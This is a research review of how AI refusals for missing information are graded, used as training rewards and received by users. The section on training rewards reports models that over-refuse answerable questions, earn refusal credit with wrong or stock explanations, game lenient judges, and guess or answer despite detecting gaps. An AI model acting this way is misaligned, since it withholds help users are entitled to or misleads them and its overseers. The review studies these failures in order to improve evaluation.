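Labeling answer attempts separately from abstention can change how a result looks. In one experiment, Lim and colleagues altered models' internal activity to make them abstain on questions they had been answering. Going by the abstention label alone, Llama 3.1 abstained 98% of the time and Qwen 3.5 88%. But 97% of Llama's replies abstained without attempting an answer, compared with 28% of Qwen's. Nearly all of Qwen's mixed replies rejected the question's premise while still giving an answer such as "no one". Human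 labels agreed fairly well with the judge on abstention (kappa 0.78), but the researchers report no such check for answer attempts.

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies how assistants handle everyday requests, such as planning a trip. One of its 23 scales covers missing information and has five classes, listed below with invented examples for a failed upload.

| Class | Example |
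|---|---|
| Asks and waits | "Could you attach the report?" |
| Proceeds and asks | "Probably about $40 million. Could you attach the report?" |
| Proceeds with flagged assumptions | "Assuming Northgate is typical of its industry, about $40 million." |
| Proceeds with unflagged assumptions | "$38 million." |
| Omits dependent content | A profile of Northgate that leaves out research without comment |

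The judge finds the first missing fact that could change the result and labels the assistant's first response to it. If more than one class seems to fit, the judge considers them in a fixed order, starting with a question that delays the answer. The order isn't a ranking of quality, because a user who wants a quick estimate may prefer a flagged assumption to a question.

These classes separate marked guesses from unmarked ones, which a pass mark doesn't, but they don't cover every refusal. "No document has come through, so I can't answer" fits none of the five because it explains the omission but neither asks for the file nor proceeds. The judge matched the majority of three people on 84% of labels across all 23 scales, but Song and colleagues don't report its accuracy on this scale.

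### Grading the same replies

Here are three mixed replies to the Northgate question after a failed upload:

- **Background:** "No document has come through, so I can't give the figure. Food companies usually include research in operating expenses. Could you attach the report?"
- **Estimate:** "No document has come through, but a company of Northgate's size would spend about $40 million. Could you attach the report so I can check?"
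- **Memory:** "No document has come through. From memory, Northgate spent $41 million, but please check that against the report."

| Scheme | Background | Estimate | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| FailSafeQA's pass mark | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Khoeurn and colleagues | Hedge | Hedge | Hedge |
| Mohammadi | Unsupported claim | Unsupported claim | Unsupported claim |
| Lim and colleagues | Abstained, no attempt | Abstained and attempted | Abstained and attempted |
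| Song and colleagues | Asks and waits | Proceeds and asks | Proceeds with flagged assumptions |

These grades follow a literal reading. A FailSafeQA judge might pass the Background reply because it declines and asks for the file, even though it also contains the sort of general answer that belongs at level 3. Because all three replies are short, the keyword rule for MARO could label them as clean refusals if they used its set phrase.

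Suppose two assistants each face 100 failed uploads. The first declines plainly 60 times and invents a figure without warning 40 times. The second declines plainly 50 times, gives the Background reply 30 times and the Estimate reply 20 times.

| Measure | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Passes FailSafeQA's mark | 60% | 50% |
| Abstains, with or without an answer | 60% | 100% |
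| Makes no attempt at an answer | 60% | 80% |

The first assistant does better on the pass mark but worse on both other measures. Even an operator who forbids general knowledge might reasonably prefer the second, because its users always learn that the file is missing. If a benchmark keeps the separate labels, an operator can choose whether to fail all 50 mixed replies or accept the 30 that give only background. With only passes and fails, the operator would have to grade the replies again.

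## What happens when the rubric becomes a training reward

Developers can also use a score for refusals to train a model, and training then builds any flaw in the score into the model's behavior. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to the same prompt, and a program or an LLM judge gives each reply a number called the reward. Training then makes higher-scoring replies more likely. Most of the experiments below use a version called GRPO. As Bottman and Oblomkov explain in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), GRPO compares each reply's reward with the average for its group and reinforces the replies above that average. If every reply in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. FailSafeQA's pass mark would therefore be a poor reward for helpfulness, since every proper refusal scores 1.

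### Paying for the right reason

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a small model to explain what is missing when it declines. They started from Qwen2.5 3B and first trained it on about 4,600 worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3. They then used reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable, with these rewards:

| Question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
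| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the right explanation of what is missing | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a wrong explanation or none | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

Correct formatting earns another point. On a question that the model can identify as answerable, its best strategy is to guess, however unsure it is, because a wrong answer loses no points and "I don't know" loses one. So this reward trains a model to identify questions that nobody could answer from the information given, but not to report that it can't read a garbled table.

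Liang and colleagues report six measures. On answerable questions, they give the share the model gets right, the share it wrongly answers with "I don't know", and its accuracy on the questions it answers without declining. On unanswerable questions, they give the share it declines, the share it declines with a correct explanation, and the share of its refusals that include a correct explanation.

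A judge decides whether the model's explanation is correct by checking that it gives the same main reason as a reference. Liang and colleagues used a strict judge with 3 billion parameters during training, because a strict judge is harder to exploit, and OpenAI's stronger o4-mini for testing. On 174 explanations for maths problems of the kind used in training, the small judge accepted 61 and o4-mini accepted 153. The small judge accepted only two that o4-mini rejected.

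But the small judge wasn't strict everywhere. The researchers also compared the two judges on 821 explanations, and the published counts imply that these include the 174. Of the other 647, o4-mini rejected 158, and the small judge accepted 60 of those. A developer who used the small judge to train a document-grounded assistant couldn't rely on the judge to be as strict as it was on maths.

Two people then checked 100 explanations, half of which o4-mini had accepted. They labelled each one reasonable or unreasonable, agreed on 94, and settled the rest by discussion. o4-mini matched their labels on 86 (kappa 0.72) and tended to be stricter than they were, so the reported rates of correct explanation are probably a little low. But a reasonable explanation doesn't necessarily help a user, and this check didn't cover the small judge that set the rewards.

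The table shows results on Abstain-Test, the researchers' own test of about 2,900 questions.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Same, worked examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
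| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.9% | 11.5% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Same, five examples in the prompt | 70.8% | 15.0% | 66.2% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 10.9% | 58.4% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

Abstain-R1 declined more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, but it also declined nearly twice as many answerable ones. Both models have an informedness of 0.48, which is the rate of declining unanswerable questions minus the rate of declining answerable ones. Matching DeepSeek-V3 is impressive for a model of this size, but Qwen2.5 32B correctly explained what was missing more often than Abstain-R1, with only five examples in its prompt. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference explanations, which may favour both itself and Abstain-R1, since Abstain-R1 learned from DeepSeek-V3's examples.

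The credit for explanations had only a small effect. When the researchers removed it and kept everything else, the model declined 50.2% of unanswerable questions with the right explanation, down from 55.1%. It seems to have learned to explain mostly from the worked examples.

None of the reinforcement learning used retrieved documents. The reading-comprehension questions in Abstain-Test come closest to this. Abstain-R1 declined 76.0% of the unanswerable ones and 29.0% of the answerable ones, and it explained 59.5% of the gaps correctly. DeepSeek-V3 did better on all three measures, with 78.0%, 15.5% and 73.5%.

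### A three-way reward, with documents

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Here a wrong answer costs more than an unnecessary refusal, the reverse of Abstain-R1's rule. They trained models on the CRAG benchmark, both with and without retrieved documents. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with documents, some of them calculated from the published scores:

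| Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| Three-way, but declining costs 0.5 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| Three-way, but declining earns 0.5 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Right-or-wrong rewards almost eliminated refusals, as the arithmetic predicts. The three-way reward halved the number of wrong answers but also reduced correct answers by about four per hundred questions. Raising the reward for declining from 0 to 0.5 removed another 3.6 wrong answers per hundred, along with 6.1 correct ones. Wei and colleagues call this excessive abstention, but an operator might still prefer it if a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a correct one does good.

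Averaged over CRAG and three other question sets, retrieval raised the trained Llama model's share of correct answers from 31.0% to 44.4%, while its share of wrong answers was roughly a fifth with or without retrieval. *TIAR* (2026) criticizes the three-way reward for fixing the break-even point between answering and declining at a 50% chance of being correct, however hard the questions are. It proposes a reward for declining that falls as the model's success rate rises.

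TruthRL gives every refusal a reward of zero, so the model gains nothing by telling the user whether the documents lacked the answer or it couldn't work the answer out. Two other rewards designed for retrieved passages have a similar gap. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds a reward for refusing when the documents are insufficient. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.5 for correct formatting and 1 for correctly judging whether the passages are sufficient. If they are, the model can get more by quoting the right evidence and giving the right answer. If they aren't, the model may add a disclaimer and a guess from general knowledge, but neither affects the reward.

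Zhao and colleagues, however, removed the supporting passages from half of their training questions and replaced them with others, many of which the search had ranked highly. The model therefore couldn't learn to decline merely by noticing a change of subject, which is what T5-XL apparently did in the earlier experiment with random passages.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model may detect that information is missing and still answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this in the reasoning that models write before they reply. In one test problem, Jenny gives away a third and then a quarter of a pizza and eats two slices, and the model is asked how many slices are left without being told how many the whole pizza had. The test also included history, science and medical questions,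 but no retrieved documents.

Before training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected the missing information in 45.3% of unanswerable questions but declined to answer only 18.6% of them. The researchers call this difference the detection-to-abstention gap. RefusalBench had scored detecting a problem separately from naming it, but its detection score depended on whether the model refused, so it couldn't show such a gap.

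The proposed remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model write a verdict on whether the question is answerable before trying to solve it. If the verdict is no, the model must stop reasoning and decline. The reward includes a point for acting on the verdict. The table compares this method with reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome.

| Model and training | Noticed the gap | Declined | Declined, if it noticed | Answerable questions attempted |
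|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, none | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 100% |
| DeepSeek 14B, outcome only | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3 30B, none | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B, outcome only | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 94.7% |

Judge-Then-Solve nearly closed the gap in both models, but Qwen3 30B still failed to detect 27% of the missing information and so couldn't act on it.

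Gu and colleagues describe the loss on answerable questions as mild, with correctness falling from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3. These figures seem to cover only the questions the model attempted, because one intermediate version has a correct rate of 89.0%, higher than its answer rate of 76.8%. If so, the share of all answerable questions answered correctly fell to about 80% for the DeepSeek model and 88% for Qwen3, which is a considerable loss.

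Li and Gu, who also worked on Judge-Then-Solve, later found that very little data can change this habit. Their AbstentionOPSD method uses no reward. The model writes replies to a single question, which asks for the cost of a payphone call but omits the initial rate. A frozen copy of the model processes the same replies, but its prompt also contains two sentences telling it to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't. Training moves the model's word-by-word probabilities towards those of the copy.

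After ten updates, Qwen3-4B gave an unsupported answer in 4.5% of cases where its reasoning had identified a gap, down from 42.7%. When the researchers put the missing rate back into the training question, the improvement in abstention disappeared, so the missing information must have caused it. The experiment closest to a failed upload used a request to answer "a general question", with no question supplied, as the single training example, and this also worked fairly well.

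The training also made Qwen3-4B decline 3.2% of answerable questions, up from none. Without any training, keeping the two sentences in the prompt raised valid abstentions from 47.0% to 74.8% and false abstentions to only 0.6%. Operators who control the prompt should probably try this before training.

### Earning refusal credit without helping

Several experiments have produced models that decline too often. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for declining answerable questions, false "I don't know" replies rose from 20.4% to 36.2%. The model also declined 82.4% of unanswerable questions and correctly explained 63.8% of the gaps, both higher than in the final version. It would therefore have beaten the final version on a score based only on questions that should be declined, such as FailSafeQA's Context Grounding, even though it was worse for most users.

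A faulty grader can have the same effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced the LLM judge in training with a simple rule-based check, their model almost entirely stopped answering. Judging by its scores, it attempted fewer than 4% of the questions and got almost none right. The rule probably rejected correct answers worded differently from the reference, so answering rarely earned a reward. This happened when the model was given retrieved documents, the setting closest to a real assistant.

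Bottman and Oblomkov produced a similar collapse on school maths without documents, using a model that was right about 70% of the time when it answered. When the reward for "I don't know" was sufficiently higher than the average reward for an answer, every run ended with the model answering at most a fifth of the problems, so it must have declined many that it could solve. It is hard to train a model out of this state, because when every reply in a group is the same refusal, none scores above the average and there is nothing to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that the usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting away from the original model, fades at the same time.

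The answerable questions used to test for over-refusal need to cover the subject people will use the assistant for. Abstain-R1, whose reinforcement learning was on maths, wrongly declined 0.4% of answerable maths questions but 50.0% of answerable fact-checking questions. The training method in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reduces the reward for refusing whenever a model refuses more often than expected.

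A model trained on a graded rubric might learn to give a stock apology with a stock suggestion. This is so far only a risk, since none of these experiments scored whether the suggested next step would work. But it is easy to write a response of this kind that a graded rubric would reward: "I'm sorry, I don't have a document that covers this. Please upload the relevant file or rephrase your question." After a failed upload, this could earn a 6 from FailSafeQA's judge. It would probably also pass with Southmoor's report in the prompt, so a model could be rewarded in both cases without working out whether the document was missing or the question was out of scope.

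An evaluator can catch a model that always declines with the same sentence by asking one question with no file, with the wrong company's report, and with the right report after removing the relevant figure. The model should get full reward only if its advice fits each case. If the judge requires the reply to identify the actual problem, a fixed sentence would fail at least two of the three cases.

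Refusals with the wrong reason have appeared in an experiment, though not one with documents. Liang and colleagues trained one version of their model without the worked examples. It declined 65.1% of unanswerable questions but gave the right explanation for only 8.5%, so about seven in eight of its refusals lacked a correct explanation. It had learned to earn the 0.3 for declining but seldom earned the 0.7 for explaining why. The strict judge may have contributed, since it would hardly ever have accepted the model's explanations early in training.

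This version also falsely declined only 12.5% of answerable questions, so its informedness was 0.53, better than the finished model's 0.48. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have chosen it. Judge-Then-Solve does not guard against this fault, because its training judge checks only whether the reply says that information is insufficient. A model could name the wrong missing fact and still get full reward.

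To check a refusal, developers can compare the assistant's stated reason for declining with the real one. For maths problems, this comparison required reference explanations and a judge. It should be easier for failed uploads, because software can detect them, and a developer could reward "no file arrived" only when the context was empty. A different judge should then grade the finished model, in case it has learned to write whatever the training judge accepts.

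## What users and deployed assistants show about explanation and redirection

The top levels of FailSafeQA's rubrics are based on the assumption that users are better off when a refusal explains the problem and tells them what to do next. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, mostly by asking people how much they liked a reply rather than checking whether they then got what they needed.

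The studies also differ in why the assistant declined. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested refusals for lack of information, the kind a document-grounded assistant should give. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested only safety refusals. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) covered technical limits in one study and policy limits in another, and *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) separated these two kinds of refusal in a large set of votes. None of the studies was designed to test an assistant that answers from documents.

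### Refusals that give a reason

Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people in the United States 18 general questions each, on subjects such as health and law, with replies written in advance. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and false answers, plus no refusals, two or four. A bare refusal was "I'm unable to answer that question." An explained one added that the assistant couldn't find enough relevant information, or had found conflicting information. These are the average satisfaction ratings for refusals, on a scale from 1 to 5:

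| Refusal | Two in 18 replies | Four in 18 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Explained | 1.91 | 1.41 |

The explanation clearly helped when refusals were rare, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance when they were frequent. However, people who got four explained refusals read each of the two explanations twice, so they may have tired of the stock wording. An assistant that names the missing report or figure each time might do better.

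Participants liked even explained refusals much less than false answers, which scored about 3.0 based on the published averages. They rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones, so not everyone was fooled. Average satisfaction was 3.38 in the group with no refusals and 3.21 in the group with two explained refusals, and two refusals rated 1.91 are enough to produce that gap. Tuning an assistant to maximise satisfaction would therefore train it to guess rather than refuse.

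However, the groups gave the assistant similar overall ratings at the end, so people could dislike a refusal without thinking worse of the assistant. The exception was people who strongly disliked uncertainty. They preferred the assistant that never refused, and were also somewhat worse at telling correct answers from false ones.

Nahar and colleagues assigned the two reasons to questions by design, regardless of whether they were true, and satisfaction didn't differ between them. Participants also couldn't act on the reasons. The experiment therefore shows that people like to get a reason, but it doesn't show that they benefit from getting the right one. They might be just as satisfied with a stock reason that hid a failed upload.

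### Refusals that offer something else

Wester and colleagues compared a brief denial with three fuller styles, which they call factual, diverting and opinionated. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant, and they generally liked the diverting style. The sample was small, with about 105 people according to Kireyev (2026) in *RAW*.

Zheng and colleagues had 480 people rate eight replies each on seven-point scales. The requests looked harmless, such as one for classic jokes, but participants had to imagine either a good or a bad motive for making them. Whatever the motive, participants liked full help most and a flat refusal least. Refusals that gave an explanation and refusals that redirected the user fell in between, and those with an explanation rated slightly higher, especially on transparency. "Partial compliance", which gives general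 information without the specifics, was the best-liked alternative to full help. It lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

Copying partial compliance into a document-grounded assistant would be a mistake. In this study, partially compliant replies were written to be vague and did not disclose that anything was being withheld. The equivalent after a failed upload is a paragraph on how food companies account for research, with no mention that Northgate's report is missing. That reply would rightly score 1, the lowest level, on FailSafeQA.

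Findings on redirection from safety studies don't fully apply to missing documents either. Zheng and colleagues tested offers of information on a related, safer topic. FailSafeQA's suggestion to ask about something the wrong report covers is similar, but "please attach the report again" is much more useful because it can get the user the answer they originally wanted. Redirection may therefore help more when a file is missing than its modest benefit in safety studies suggests.

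### Choosing between two replies

Users of the website Chatbot Arena send a prompt, see replies from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. Pasch analysed 49,938 of these comparisons with a classifier that labelled 88% of test replies correctly. The classifier separates refusals on ethical grounds from "technical" ones, where the model lacks the ability or the information, and also labels replies that state a limitation but attempt the task anyway.

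| Reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Attempt with a technical caveat | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Attempt with an ethical caveat | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Technical refusals won twice as often as ethical ones. After adjusting for the models involved and for features such as length, a technical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 21 percentage points and an ethical one by 37. People therefore probably mind hearing that information is missing less than studies of safety refusals suggest. However, the technical category is broad and includes refusals from models that can't look up today's gold price, so these results don't measure reactions to missing documents specifically.

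Attempts with a technical caveat won the vote nearly twice as often as technical refusals. These attempts resemble the mixed responses that FailSafeQA marks as failures. Voters often can't tell whether such an attempt is correct, so their votes are better evidence of what people like than of what helps them.

Pasch also tested whether longer refusals win more often. Among ethical refusals, the win rate was 9 points higher for each standard deviation of added length. Among technical refusals, it was 2.6 points higher, which could be due to chance. Pasch concludes that length helps only ethical refusals, but both estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them could also be due to chance.

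Technical refusals won slightly more often when their wording was closer to the prompt, by 2.5 points per standard deviation. This weakly supports naming Northgate's 2017 report instead of using a stock apology, but an unfounded claim about what that report discloses would be just as close to the prompt.

### What it means when a user leaves

Conversation logs show what people did after a refusal, but not whether the refusal helped them. A model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so Kireyev compares how often users sent another message in each case. The study covers 15 models and only prompts with some sign of risky content. It has precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and conversation set. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six there was no clear effect.

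A simple comparison of refused and answered prompts would greatly overstate how often refusals make users leave. Users of the model Koala-13B were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points after adjusting for the prompts, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early anyway.

Continuing the conversation after a refusal isn't necessarily a good sign either. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Kireyev doesn't separate the effect of refusing from the effect of the wording. For one version of GPT-4 Turbo, continuation fell by 16.6 points after short refusals and 9.6 points after long ones. Fuller refusals may therefore lose fewer users, but the short and long refusals may have come in response to different prompts.

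With a document-grounded assistant, a good refusal may make people leave sooner. Suppose 100 users ask for Northgate's research spending, and the assistant tells them to look in an investor presentation on the company's website. Seventy leave, and 50 of those find the figure. Another 100 users ask the same question and get "I can't answer that." Fifty leave with nothing, and the other 50 reword the question several times without success. Counting how many users continue would rate the useless refusal higher, because 50 users continue after it and only 30 continue after the helpful one.

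### Two assistants in public use

The Protein Data Bank archives the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Its American branch, RCSB, received about 19,000 messages in 2025 from researchers submitting structures. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAG assistant that answers these researchers' questions from the archive's documentation.

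It handles off-topic messages and gaps in the documentation separately. Before any search, a language model classifies each message and turns away sales pitches, job applications and spam. If a message passes but the search doesn't find enough to answer it, the assistant has instructions to admit this and send the user to the feedback section, through which they can reach the support team. (If the document database itself is down when the assistant starts, the software detects this and keeps checking until it returns. That is the closest equivalent to a failed upload, and the right advice would be to try again shortly.)

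This design makes some reasons for declining easy to record, because the software can log when the filter rejects a message. Only refusals written after the search would need an LLM judge. But the feedback records that Chithari and colleagues describe contain the question, the start of the answer, its length, the number of references and a star rating, but not whether the assistant declined or why. Their evaluation is preliminary and internal, and they report no refusal rates.

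Redirecting users to the support team may also fail to get them an answer. Users don't log in, and the records as described include no contact details, so it isn't clear how the team would reply. A judge that reads only the assistant's message would still give it full credit for sending the user to a human.

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, answers from official guidance and can decline at several points. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from October 2025, software rejects any question that contains a phone number, email address or card number, and informs the user. In the next step, according to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a model sorts messages into types such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that the guidance can answer. This is partly meant to give people "a constructive way forward" when the assistant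 can't do what they ask. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the assistant gives a partial answer. A final check can still block the reply.

The help users need depends on why the assistant declined. Someone who typed a phone number can delete it and ask again, while someone who wants advice on their own case may need to talk to a person.

The most detailed results are in the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), which covers two pilots with more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions. In the first pilot, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased a question, so the team had the assistant ask clarifying questions. It now answers 88% of in-scope questions. The team gives no earlier rate, so we can't tell how much the clarifying questions helped.

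The results don't show how many of the other 12% were failed searches, gaps in the guidance or over-refusals. They also don't show what share of all questions the assistant declined. The team analysed 4,764 user journeys in the first pilot, but its published findings don't cover what people did after a refusal. In the app pilot, 73% of survey respondents found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied, which matches 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses the team lists. These ratings cover the whole service, not its refusals specifically.

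The accuracy score may discourage good partial refusals. Assessors rated 90% of answers accurate, and the Government Digital Service says the inaccurate ones often addressed only part of a question. But it also advises that a partial answer that admits its limits is better than a misleading one, so an assistant that followed this advice more often could score lower. A higher answer rate isn't necessarily better either, since GPT-4o gave many wrong answers to PolicyBench's questions about government rules.

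### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to test whether users do better with a level 6 refusal than with a level 4 one. Such a study would ask participants to find a checkable figure, like Northgate's research spending, and pay them for correct answers. The assistant would be unable to answer for one of three reasons: the upload failed, the file was the wrong company's report, or the report lacked the figure. In each situation, half the participants would get a level 4 refusal and half would get a level 6 one.

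The main measure would be how many people find the correct figure within, say, ten minutes. The researchers would also count how many submit a wrong figure, and ask about satisfaction separately. If 60% succeed after a level 4 refusal, the study would need about 355 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. Six groups would need about 2,100 people, which is a lot but reasonable for an online study.

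The extra help in a level 6 reply may well matter more in some situations than in others. "No document has come through, so I can't answer that" is a level 4 reply, but most people could guess from it that they should attach the file again. When the report is the wrong one, a level 4 reply doesn't have to explain the mismatch, so the extra help could matter much more.

A useful addition would be a group of users who get confident but useless advice, such as uploading the same report again when it doesn't contain the requested figure. If satisfaction rises in that group while success falls, user ratings can't show whether a rubric rewards the right refusals.

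An operator could run a simpler version on real users. Kireyev points out that an experiment on whether to refuse risky prompts is ethically difficult because the assistant would have to answer some of them. Varying only the wording of a refusal for missing information avoids this problem. An operator would probably have enough traffic, too. GOV.UK Chat handled more than 15,000 questions in the weeks after its quiet release in March 2026, according to Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). The operator could record whether people rephrased the question, followed a link or left, and the next day could message those who left to ask whether they had found their answer.
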